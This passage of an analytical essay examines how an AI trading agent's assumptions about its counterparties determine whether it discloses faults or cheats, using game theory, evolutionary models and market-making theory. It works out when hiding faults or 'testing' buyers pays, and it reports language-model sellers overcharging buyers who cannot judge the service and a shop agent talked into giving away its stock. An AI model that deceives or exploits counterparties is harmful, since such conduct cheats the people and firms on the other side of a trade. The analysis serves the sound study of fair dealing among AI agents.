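# How assumed counterparty populations shape the cooperativeness of AI trading agents

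## What a trading agent assumes about the parties it will meet

An AI trading agent is software that buys, sells or sets prices for a person or firm (its principal) without asking for approval at every step. Such agents are now reaching ordinary shoppers. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) interprets the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want AI to make purchases for them, although retailers may not want these agents on their sites. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that shop, set prices and bargain, sometimes with other agents. The counterparty, meaning the other side of a trade, may be a person, a firm or another AI agent.

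An agent rarely knows much about its counterparty before a trade begins, so it has to act on an assumption about the mix of parties it may meet. This assumed population may differ considerably from the actual population, which is the mix of parties the agent does meet. The assumption can determine whether the agent deals fairly or takes advantage of its counterparties.

### A van with a hidden fault

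Suppose a dealer's agent is selling a used van with a worn gearbox. The buyer's agent offers an older van in part exchange, which has a fault that only the buyer's side knows about. Each agent can disclose or hide the fault in its own side's van. The dealer's agent cannot tell whether the buyer's agent would notice the gearbox, would punish the dealer later, or is hiding something itself.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives the example of a used-vehicle seller who gets a higher price by hiding a fault from a buyer. But buyers gradually come to expect every used vehicle to be bad, so good vehicles lose value.

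The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint gain. Game theorists call the fair move (here, disclosing) cooperation and the unfair move (hiding) defection. The table gives the dealer's payoff first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer's agent discloses | Buyer's agent hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Dealer's agent discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Dealer's agent hides** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

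If both sides disclose their vans' faults, each pays a correct price and gains 3. If only one side hides its van's faults, it sells a faulty van for the price of a sound one and gains 5, while the honest side gains nothing. If both hide faults, each overpays for a faulty van but still gains 1.

When the two agents trade only once, each earns more by hiding, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other hides. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had disclosed.

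Repeated trade can give both sides a reason to cooperate, because each can respond in later trades to how it was treated, especially if neither knows which trade will be the last. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, describe the problem that arises in a market that everyone knows will run for 16 rounds. A seller has no reason to protect its reputation in the final round. Buyers foresee this, so a reputation is worth nothing in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An open-ended relationship has no known last round from which to begin this reasoning, so lasting cooperation can be in both sides' interest.

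### Three types of counterparty

A type is a kind of counterparty, defined by how it responds to what the agent does. Three matter most here.

An exploitable (or naive) counterparty keeps cooperating, or keeps accepting bad terms, no matter how the agent treats it. One example is a buyer's agent that trusts every description of a van. Sellers can be exploitable too. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists talked an AI shop agent in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

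A retaliatory counterparty cooperates at first and punishes bad treatment. Under tit for tat, it copies the agent's last move. For example, a fleet buyer that discovers a dealer hid a gearbox fault will hide a fault in its own next trade-in, then go back to disclosing faults once the dealer does. Under grim trigger, a single hidden fault ends cooperation for good. Hadfield and Koh point out that parties other than the victim can also punish a cheat if they have shared records of past behavior that agents cannot erase or fake.

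A mimicking counterparty follows the same policy as the agent, because it copies that policy or runs the same model. If the dealer and the fleet buyer both license one model and give it similar instructions, their agents may well make the same choice. Hadfield and Koh discuss the possibility of one agent being copied within and between firms, though their worry is that the copies would all make the same mistakes. Against an exact mimic, the agent does better by disclosing, since both sides get 3 if they disclose and 1 if they don't. Douglas Hofstadter, who proposed that an agent can reason this way even in a single trade, called the idea superrationality. Mainstream game theory rejects it because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

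Over ten trades, an agent that always discloses earns 30 from any of these counterparties. An agent that always hides earns 50 from an exploitable counterparty, 14 from a retaliatory one (5 on the first trade and 1 on each of the other nine) and 10 from a mimicking one.

### Prior, updating and best response

The prior is the probability an agent assigns to each type before it sees the counterparty act. The dealer's agent might start by assuming a 60% chance that the buyer is exploitable and a 40% chance that it is retaliatory.

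Updating means revising those probabilities after seeing what the counterparty does. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) study such agents in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. In the usual version, the agent multiplies its prior for each type by the probability that this type would have taken each action seen so far, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the dealer's agent has hidden the gearbox fault, and in the next trade the buyer's agent hides something too. If a retaliatory buyer would do that 90% of the time and an exploitable one only 10% of the time, perhaps by accident, the probability that the buyer is exploitable falls from 60% to about 14%.

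Exploitable and retaliatory counterparties behave identically as long as the agent treats them well, so an agent that always discloses never learns which kind it is dealing with. To find out, it has to cheat the counterparty, and a grim-trigger buyer will never cooperate with it again after that.

The best response is the policy that earns the agent most, given what it believes about the counterparty. If the dealer's agent is sure that the buyer is exploitable, its best response is to hide every fault. If it is sure that the buyer will play tit for tat over exactly ten trades, its best response is to disclose faults in the first nine and hide them in the last, for a total of 32. If it is unsure which type of buyer it faces, its best response depends on the probability of each type and on how long the relationship will last.

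An agent's prior beliefs about a counterparty's type can affect its long-run payoffs even when it learns the true type within a few rounds. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 simple two-player games. The algorithm chose among ten candidate types, which always included the true one, and often identified it after three to five rounds. Long-run payoffs still differed between priors, because the prior shaped the agent's opening moves and the other player adapted to them, which changed how the rest of the game was played. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes enlarged it. The experiment varied the prior itself, so it provides direct evidence about the effect of beliefs, but it measured payoffs across many kinds of games and did not examine fair dealing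 in particular.

### Exploitation and hard bargaining

Exploitation means taking a gain at a counterparty's expense that it would refuse if it understood the situation or could respond. Hard bargaining between informed parties is not exploitation. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. A seller who holds out for $1.90 is bargaining hard, but the buyer knows what it is getting and can walk away. The buyer of the van would refuse the price if it knew about the gearbox.

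Ordinary bargaining is not always easy to tell from exploitation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rate the honesty of bargaining agents from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement scores 1, and keeping quiet about one's own limit price scores 2. Agents that are open about their limit price score higher. Silence about a limit price is part of ordinary bargaining, but lying about it is much closer to exploitation. In one of their simulated sales, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A trusting buyer would overpay but still get the goods it expected.

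Unequal skill makes exploitation even harder to identify. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early findings that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Winning through skill becomes exploitation when the weaker agent accepts terms that its principal would have rejected on reading them.

### How a prior gets into an agent

The most transparent method is to list the possible types of counterparty and give each a probability. It goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 used types to model what players do not know about one another. Albrecht and colleagues describe a version in which a type can be any program that takes in the history of play and returns the next action, and they name automated trading as one application. An expert can write the list by hand, or a computer can generate it from past data. Anyone can read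 and change this prior, but it may leave out the type of counterparty the agent meets.

A learning agent can also acquire a prior from its training partners without anyone writing it down. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against other learning agents and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, with no labels identifying the type of opponent. The agents learned to infer the type from the history of play, and they learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only with another learner learned to defect. The researchers changed the training partners and told the agents nothing about a population.

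Language models add a third route, since they pick up assumptions from their training text and users can add more in the prompt. Kim (2025) shows both in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. Kim had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who reason perfectly, and expect everyone else to do the same, pick 0. The models were told that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". For 21 of the 28, the guesses clearly depended on the label, with a typical guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The prompts didn't describe how humans or AIs play, so the models must have drawn those assumptions from training. The game involves no trade and no chance to cheat, so the result shows what the models assume about other players' reasoning but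 not how those assumptions affect fairness.

A prompt can be far more specific. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave some of their bargaining agents a range for the other side's limit price, with every value equally likely. This is a prior in the strict sense, but it concerns what the counterparty will pay, not whether it will retaliate.

In tests reported in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 calculated an opponent's action probabilities almost exactly when it was given the opponent's rules. In a separate set of 24 matches, a model was told neither the opponent's rules nor its identity, and the beliefs it reported about the opponent were less accurate than a constant guess. A trading agent may therefore act sensibly on a population described in its prompt and still fail to recognize the population it actually meets.

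### Two reasons to deal fairly

A trading agent may disclose a gearbox fault because it expects the buyer to punish cheating. Its fairness then depends on its beliefs about buyers, and it may stop being fair if it assumes a different population. Another agent may disclose the fault because it gives weight to the buyer's welfare, so its fairness depends on its values. The two agents behave alike as long as every counterparty can retaliate. Their behavior diverges when a counterparty can't retaliate, or when both sides know that a trade is their last.

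The payoffs show roughly how much weight the agent must give the buyer's earnings before it will disclose. Suppose it counts each point the buyer earns as worth *w* points of its own. In a single trade with a buyer that is certain to disclose, disclosing is worth 3 + 3*w* to the agent and hiding is worth 5, so it discloses only if *w* is above two-thirds. An agent with only a mild concern for the buyer would therefore hide when the buyer cannot defend itself.

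Erlei and Meub's experiment comes close to this test. They had GPT-5.1 agents sell a service to other GPT-5.1 agents that could not judge what they needed. Sellers could provide a cheap treatment, which cost them 2 and fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost them 6 and fixed everything. When there were no rules against cheating and no future rounds, sellers given no goal or told to maximize their own payoff always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Sellers mostly did not cheat when told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the total payoff of both. Every agent was told that the other players were AI agents, so this information stayed the same while the sellers' goals changed.

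Repeated play did little to restrain the sellers that had no such goal, even when buyers could recognize a seller from one round to the next. Buyers looked at the price and kept returning to sellers that had cheated them, so those sellers had little punishment to fear.

Fairness based on values can be unprofitable. The sellers that maximized total payoff lost money on average over the 16 rounds, which few principals would accept. An agent that stays generous whatever the other side does can also be exploited. It is unclear how closely a one-line instruction resembles a value that a model would keep under pressure, and Erlei and Meub tested only one model.

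### What a study can vary

Researchers can change what an agent is told to expect (the told belief), its training partners, or the actual partners it meets after training. Any of these may change how cooperative the agent is, and researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for that of another.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, placed language models in groups of five that could pay into a shared pool. In one set of experiments, they told the models that the other players were all AI, all human, a mixture or unknown. In others, they varied the actual partners and hid their identities behind anonymous labels. Qwen Plus, a model from Alibaba, contributed in 62% of cases when it played with copies of itself and everyone could talk. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents, cooperation held at 99.5%. Qwen had been told nothing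 new about the population and was responding to what the others said and did, so the change is not evidence of what it assumes about other players before meeting them.

To separate the effect of what people are told about an opponent from the effect of the opponent itself, an experiment has to vary both. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, did so with 1,395 people in an auction where both bidders pay what they bid and only the higher bidder wins the prize. Some participants read that they faced, or might face, a human, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally. Others read nothing about the opponent. With the actual opponent held fixed, mentioning a human raised the typical price by 6.7% of the prize's value, and mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8%. With the description held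 fixed, facing either AI instead of a human lowered the price by 9.3%. Ferraz and Houf never lied to participants, so they could not test every combination, such as a human opponent described as a machine. They also could not choose the partners their participants had dealt with before the experiment. With an AI agent, researchers could vary the training partners as well as the description and the actual opponent.

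## Theory: when a belief about counterparties makes exploitation pay

The dealer's agent can calculate how many exploitable buyers it would have to expect for cheating to be its best response. That number depends heavily on how the remaining buyers react to being cheated.

Suppose the payoffs per trade are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that after each trade there is a 90% chance of another with the same buyer. The relationship lasts ten trades on average, but neither side knows in advance which trade will be the last. To value a policy, the agent multiplies each trade's payoff by the chance that the trade takes place (1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on) and adds up the results, so a steady payoff of 3 per trade is worth 30.

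Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses the same four payoffs. He notes that the average of 5 and 0 must be below 3, or two players could gain by taking turns cheating each other. He also points out that no policy is best against every opponent. For example, the best an agent can do against a player that always defects is to defect too.

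### Hiding every fault

The totals are the same as for exactly ten trades. Always hiding earns 50 from an exploitable buyer, 14 from a retaliatory one and 10 from a copy. Tit for tat earns 30 from each, because none of these buyers hides a fault first.

Suppose a share *p* of buyers is exploitable and the rest are retaliatory. Always hiding beats tit for tat when 50*p* + 14(1 − *p*) > 30, so *p* must be above 16/36, or about 44%. If the rest are copies instead, the condition is 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 30, and the threshold rises to 50%.

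An agent chooses its policy based on the share of buyers it assumes are exploitable, but its earnings depend on the actual share. An agent that assumes 60% of buyers are exploitable and 40% are retaliatory expects to earn 35.6 from always hiding, so it hides. If only 20% are exploitable, it earns 21.2 on average instead of the 30 it could have earned, and its principal bears the loss. The exploitable buyers get 0 instead of 30 whether or not the agent's assumption was right.

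The threshold also depends on how long relationships last. If *d* is the chance of another trade, the threshold with retaliatory buyers is 1 − 1/(2*d*). It is zero when *d* is one half, so the presence of any exploitable buyers makes hiding more profitable. The threshold approaches 50% as *d* approaches 1, but never exceeds it. An agent that expects most of its buyers to be exploitable therefore does better by always hiding than by playing tit for tat, however long its relationships last.

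### Testing a buyer first

An agent can also test each buyer once before deciding whether to exploit it. In one simple policy, the agent hides a fault in the first trade and discloses in the second. If the buyer discloses in the second trade despite having lost out in the first, the agent assumes the buyer is exploitable and hides every fault from then on. If the buyer hides something in the second trade, the agent discloses in the third and then plays tit for tat.

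| Agent's policy | Exploitable buyer | Tit-for-tat buyer | Grim-trigger buyer | Copy of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always hide | 50 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Test once | 48.2 | 29.3 | 12.29 | 11.8 |

The figures for testing come from adding up the trades:

- Against an exploitable buyer, the agent earns 5, then 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, then 5 per trade from the third trade on, which is worth 40.5.
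- Against tit for tat, it earns 5, then nothing, then 3 per trade, worth 24.3.
- Against grim trigger, it earns 5, then nothing for two trades, then 1 per trade, worth 7.29.
- Two copies both hide in the first trade and both disclose in the second. Each then takes the other for an easy victim, and both hide for good. They earn 1, 2.7 and 8.1.

Against tit for tat, an agent that tests gains 2 in the first trade and loses an expected 2.7 in the second, so it ends up only 0.7 behind an agent that never cheats. Against an exploitable buyer, it ends up 18.2 ahead. If all the other buyers play tit for tat, testing therefore beats never cheating once about 4% of buyers are exploitable, less than a tenth of the share that would justify always hiding. Testing remains the best of the three policies until about 89% are exploitable, above which always hiding is better.

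The result is very different when the buyers who can't be exploited are unforgiving. Testing lowers the agent's payoff by 17.71 against a grim trigger buyer, and it beats tit for tat only if at least about 49% of buyers are exploitable. Even then, always hiding earns more than testing from both kinds of buyer. If the other buyers are copies instead, testing is worthwhile only when more than 50% of buyers are exploitable.

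Longer relationships sharpen this contrast. With a 99% chance of another trade, the threshold for always hiding rises to about 49%, but the threshold for testing a population of tit-for-tat players falls to about 0.5%. The agent still loses less than 1 by testing, and it has far longer to profit from any exploitable buyer it finds. The prospect of future trade, which usually supports cooperation, therefore makes testing more attractive when punishment is brief.

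A few unforgiving buyers can protect the others if the agent can't tell them apart in advance. If 10% of buyers are exploitable and the rest are a mixture of tit for tat and grim trigger, testing stops being profitable once about 7% of all buyers use grim trigger. But against an agent that does test, a grim-trigger buyer earns only 15.84, while a tit-for-tat buyer earns 28.8. A buyer that has met such an agent would therefore prefer to have been forgiving itself while other buyers were unforgiving.

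The tester's fair move in the third trade also matters, because an exploiter of this kind has to accept its punishment to succeed. Hofstadter describes a program called JOSS, entered in a computer tournament, which played tit for tat but had a 10% chance of defecting whenever the other side had just cooperated. When JOSS did this against tit for tat, its opponent defected on the next move, JOSS retaliated, and the two kept taking turns defecting. After another unprovoked defection by JOSS, both defected for the rest of the match. If the testing agent went straight to tit for tat in the third trade, it would start the same alternation and earn 26.3 instead of 29.3.

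### A small doubt in a game of known length

None of this applies directly when both sides know which trade will be last, because cooperation then unravels backward from that trade. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about one player is enough to prevent the unraveling.

In the main model, one player (here, the buyer) believes there is a small chance, δ, that the other (the seller) can only play tit for tat. Otherwise the seller maximizes its own payoff. If a payoff-maximizing seller hides a fault just after the buyer has disclosed one, both sides then know that the seller isn't a tit-for-tat player. The usual unraveling argument applies, and both hide faults in every remaining trade, so the seller gains once but loses everything that further cooperation would have brought.

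The buyer has a reason to keep disclosing while many trades remain. It gains from cooperation in all of them if the seller plays tit for tat, and can stop after one bad trade if the seller does not. With enough trades ahead, even a small δ makes this gamble worthwhile. The seller can work this out too, and it can share in the gains by behaving exactly as a tit-for-tat player would.

Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. On that scale, cheating an honest partner in the van example is worth 2, and being the honest partner is worth −½. With *n* trades left, a buyer that has just disclosed and still puts the chance of tit for tat at δ can expect at least δ*n* − ½. The seller can secure that much, minus an amount that doesn't grow with *n*, by imitating tit for tat. Cheating gives it at most 2, and only once, so imitation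 is better when *n* is large enough.

In every equilibrium of the model, the number of trades in which either side cheats has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. In equilibria that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other, neither side cheats while more than 3 + 6/δ trades remain. If δ is 5%, that threshold is 123 trades, so in a relationship of 1,000 trades, at least the first 877 are fair, even if the seller cares only about its own payoff.

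These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. With slightly different payoffs and a buyer that is certain of facing tit for tat, their formula allows cheating in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one. The formula also does not limit cheating in short relationships. With δ at 5%, it allows cheating at any point in 100 trades.

Cooperation here depends on the buyer believing that the seller may be the right type, and the seller behaves well to preserve that belief. If the buyer instead suspected that the seller was exploitable, it would want to cheat, and the seller would gain nothing from encouraging the suspicion. A reputation for kindness sustains cooperation less reliably than one for tit for tat. In a second model, where each player thinks the other may simply enjoy mutual cooperation, long cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If only one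 player thinks this, both defect throughout.

The doubt can be indirect. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation survives even if the buyer knows that the seller is an ordinary maximizer, as long as the seller isn't sure that the buyer knows. The seller keeps up the pretense, and the buyer goes along with it because both do well. This suggests that transparency could undermine cooperation between AI agents, because if everyone knows for certain that a model only maximizes its principal's profit, its agents have no such reputation to protect.

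Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model on human players. Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

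### Trading with a likely copy

Fair dealing can be worthwhile for an agent facing a copy of itself, even in a single trade. Suppose the dealer's agent thinks that the buyer's agent will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*. If it discloses, it gets 3 when the choices match and nothing when they differ, so it expects 3*q*. If it hides, it gets 1 when they match and 5 when they differ, so it expects *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Disclosing is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent that matches the agent 90% of the time, and concludes that cooperating seems prudent. With the van payoffs, disclosing would then be worth 2.7 and hiding 1.4. Researchers have given language models similarity scores of this kind.

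Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. Disclosing is good evidence that a near-copy will disclose too, so above 71% the agent should disclose. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action causes. Disclosing cannot change the buyer's choice, so the agent should hide, as in any other single trade.

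Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defends the causal answer. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take a visible $1,000, and will also receive $1 million if a predictor expected them to leave the $1,000. Lewis argues that the other player in a prisoner's dilemma is another such predictor, because a replica's choice is evidence about one's own. Even a poor replica can be enough, since with those sums an evidential reasoner leaves the $1,000 as soon as the estimated reliability exceeds 50.05%. The van payoffs require a much closer match because the reward for cheating is larger relative to the value of the other side's cooperation.

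Lewis accepts that people who cooperate with a similar partner will probably find that the partner cooperated too. He would still defect, even if he were certain that both would choose alike, because defecting would leave him a thousand dollars better off than cooperating, whatever the other did. The opposing argument is that two players who reason like him reliably end up with less than two who cooperate. Lewis treats the other player's choice as already settled, while the opposing argument is about how a way of reasoning performs when both players use it.

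A developer that chooses one policy for every copy of an agent can avoid the dispute. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of the dilemma in which both players' policies are compiled from the same source code. Whoever writes that code causes both choices, so even a causal reasoner would write "disclose". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* likewise argues that an algorithm that will face a perfect copy of itself should not follow causal decision theory.

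The developer can apply this reasoning to a mixed population. If all the counterparties that aren't copies are exploitable, disclosing in single trades is the best policy when more than half the population are copies. If the others always hide, the threshold falls to one third, because the agent gains less by cheating them. The 50% threshold for always hiding in repeated trade also depends on the assumption that changing the agent's policy changes the copy's policy.

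The argument is weaker for the principals who use the agent. A car dealer can change its own agent's instructions but not those of the fleet buyer's agent, so it faces the original dilemma and can gain by telling its agent to hide faults from a counterpart that still discloses them. If many principals did so, the agents would no longer behave alike, as the argument requires. A developer's choice of policy therefore supports fair dealing only to the extent that users cannot easily override it.

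### How a securities dealer prices its suspicions

In a related problem, a financial dealer is the party at risk. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a dealer that offers to sell one share at an ask price and buy one at a bid price. Some customers know what the share is worth, while others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The dealer can't tell which kind of customer it is facing, and competition forces its expected profit to zero.

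Suppose the share is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a fraction *m* of customers is informed. Informed customers buy if the value is 1 and sell if it is 0, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the value is 1, the chance that the next customer buys is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If the value is 0, it is (1 − *m*)/2. By Bayes' rule, when a customer buys, the dealer should put the chance of a high value at (1 + *m*)/2, so this is its ask price. Its bid is (1 − *m*)/2 by the same reasoning. The spread, which is the difference between the two prices, is *m*.

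If 20% of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40. It loses 0.40 on each trade with an informed customer and gains an average of 0.10 on each trade with an uninformed one, so it breaks even, with the uninformed customers covering its losses to the informed ones. This is not exploitation as long as the uninformed customers see both prices and can refuse to trade, but the dealer's assumption about the population still determines the prices they get.

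If the dealer assumes that a share *m′* of customers are informed when the true share is *m*, it earns (*m′* − *m*)/2 per trade on average. When the true share is 20%, a dealer that assumes 40% makes 0.10 per trade and doubles what uninformed customers pay, at least until a competitor undercuts it. A dealer that assumes 10% loses 0.05 per trade.

Poor information can have the same effect as a prior that is too trusting. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (Nakamura, 2026) studies a pricing system that receives the direction of each customer's trade, buy or sell, but with the direction sometimes reversed to protect privacy. If 30% of customers are informed and the direction is wrong 10% of the time, the system sets a spread of 0.24 instead of 0.30 and loses 0.03 per trade.

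Expecting harmless counterparties has opposite effects in the two examples. The securities dealer offers better prices when it expects many uninformed customers, because customers can compare its posted prices and competition makes it pass the savings on to them. The car dealer's agent cheats when it expects many exploitable buyers. It profits from a fault that they can't see, so a competitor's honesty may not attract them. How an agent treats a trusting population therefore depends on the market as well as on the agent's beliefs.

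### When experience fails to correct a wrong prior

An agent with a wrong prior might learn the truth by trading. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this happens. In its model, two players meet in an infinitely repeated game. Each knows its own payoffs, has private beliefs about the other's strategy, and plays a best response to those beliefs. The beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other is using. If they do, both players eventually predict the course of play accurately, and their play settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

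The prior can be badly wrong and still meet this condition. Giving the true type a 1% probability is enough, but a probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) note in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* that the result about accurate prediction holds whatever strategy the agent itself follows. So it applies to an agent that cheats as well as to one that deals fairly.

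A grain of truth is harder to guarantee when the counterparty is also learning, because its strategy then depends on its own beliefs and may not match any on the agent's list. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which players who are uncertain about one another almost never learn to predict their opponents, even approximately. Kalai and Lehrer's result also requires an infinitely repeated game. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that in long but finite games the same condition does not ensure play close to a Nash equilibrium.

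Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the agent will accurately predict what happens given how it behaves, not that it will learn what would have happened if it had behaved differently. For instance, an agent that always discloses never learns which buyers it could have cheated, and those buyers are safer as a result.

Pessimism can leave an agent equally ignorant, with worse results. Suppose some buyers are cautious and hide a fault in the first trade, then copy the agent's previous move. Others always hide. If the agent hides in every trade, both kinds are certain to do the same, so Bayes' rule leaves its prior unchanged however many trades it completes.

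To tell a cautious buyer from one that always hides, the agent would have to disclose first. The test that loses the least is to disclose in the first trade, hide in the second, and see what the buyer does in the second. A buyer that always hides will hide again, and the agent ends up with 9 instead of the 10 it would have earned by hiding throughout. A cautious buyer will disclose, so the agent can disclose from the third trade on and earn 26.37 in total. The test is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance that a buyer is cautious is more than about 6%. An agent that puts the chance at 3% will hide every fault, earn 10 from each buyer and find every prediction confirmed, even if all its buyers are cautious and it could have earned 27 from each by disclosing from the start.

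The agent's prior contained a grain of truth, meaning it gave the buyer's true type some probability, and the agent's predictions were right. Converging to a Nash equilibrium would not have helped, because hiding in every trade is one. Game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium when each player's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what it never tries. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical check that an agent can run during play to see whether a counterparty's actions fit the types on its list. The check would miss this error because the buyer's actions fit perfectly.

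The opposite mistake is easier to discover. An agent that overestimates the number of exploitable buyers will cheat them and find out in the next trade which ones retaliate. Even if those buyers never forgive it, the agent can treat later buyers better.

Glosten and Milgrom describe a similar trap in their market. If too many customers are informed and the rest are not eager enough to trade, there may be no price at which the dealer can break even. The dealer then sets its buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody trades. The dealer learns customers' information from their trades, so a closed market stays closed until the informed customers leave or their information comes out some other way. In their model the dealer knows the true share of informed customers. A dealer that overestimated it could close the market unnecessarily, and would then see no orders that might correct its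 estimate.

They also suggest a way out of the trap, which exists partly because the dealer has to break even on every trade. Everyone could be better off if the dealer had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others, for example by having some monopoly power with a limit on its spread. A trading agent's principal would need to let it take similar losses, because the agent has to accept a small expected loss when it discloses a fault to a buyer that may well cheat in return, in order to find out whether the buyer can be trusted.

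## Evolutionary models: how strategies change the population they meet

So far the dealer's agent has faced a mix of buyers that stays the same whatever it does. In a real market, buyers who lose money may leave or become more careful, and firms may copy the agents that earn the most. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of change. In its simplest models, each party follows a fixed strategy and has no beliefs about anyone else. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, which changes the actual population.

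In these models, "evolution" can mean a change in beliefs and norms as well as biological change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, 2002). *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives three ways strategies evolve among people: they keep using what has worked for them, they copy others who do better, or they lose their positions after doing badly.

### The replicator equation

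Suppose a strategy makes up a share *x* of the population and earns *f* on average against the current mix, while the whole population averages *f̄*. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

A strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In a version with separate generations, each share is multiplied by *f*/*f̄*, the strategy's payoff divided by the average payoff. Bayes' rule has the same form, with probabilities in place of shares and likelihoods in place of payoffs. A strategy with a share of zero therefore stays at zero, just as a type with a prior probability of zero does.

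With the van payoffs and a 90% chance of another trade after each one, three simple strategies earn these totals:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If the population contains only the first two, always defect earns more against both and takes over. In a mixture of tit for tat and always defect, the outcome depends on their starting shares. If tit for tat has a share *t*, it earns more when 30*t* + 9(1 − *t*) > 14*t* + 10(1 − *t*), which simplifies to 17*t* > 1. Tit for tat therefore spreads if it starts with more than 1/17 of the population, or about 5.9%.

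Axelrod uses the same payoffs but gets about 5%, because he assumes that the newcomers are a tiny group who meet one another more often than chance would predict, while the defectors meet only defectors. A newcomer then outscores the defectors, who each score 10, if more than 1/21 of its dealings are with other newcomers. A few honest dealers could therefore survive in a market full of cheats, even if most of their dealings were with them.

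When a population contains unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit for tat, the defectors do well at first, for example when the starting shares are 60%, 20% and 20% respectively.

| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 26.5 |
| 5 | 23% | 60% | 17% | 17.7 |
| 9 | 3% | 78% | 19% | 12.2 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 43% | 56% | 17.2 |
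| 20 | 0.4% | 3% | 97% | 28.9 |

The defectors increase in number while there are cooperators to exploit. By generation 9 almost none of those cooperators are left, so the defectors mostly meet one another or parties that retaliate, and tit for tat then takes over.

This recovery depends on enough retaliators surviving until the cooperators are nearly gone. If the population starts with 78% cooperators, 20% defectors and 2% tit for tat, the share of tit for tat has fallen below 1% by then. Tit for tat needs a share above 1/17 to do better than defection, so the defectors take over permanently.

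Tit for tat's victory isn't final either. Once the defectors have gone, unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as tit for tat, so their share can drift upward. If it exceeds 4/9 of the population (about 44%), a few defectors can return profitably. The dealer's agent would start hiding every fault at the same threshold.

### Axelrod's tournaments

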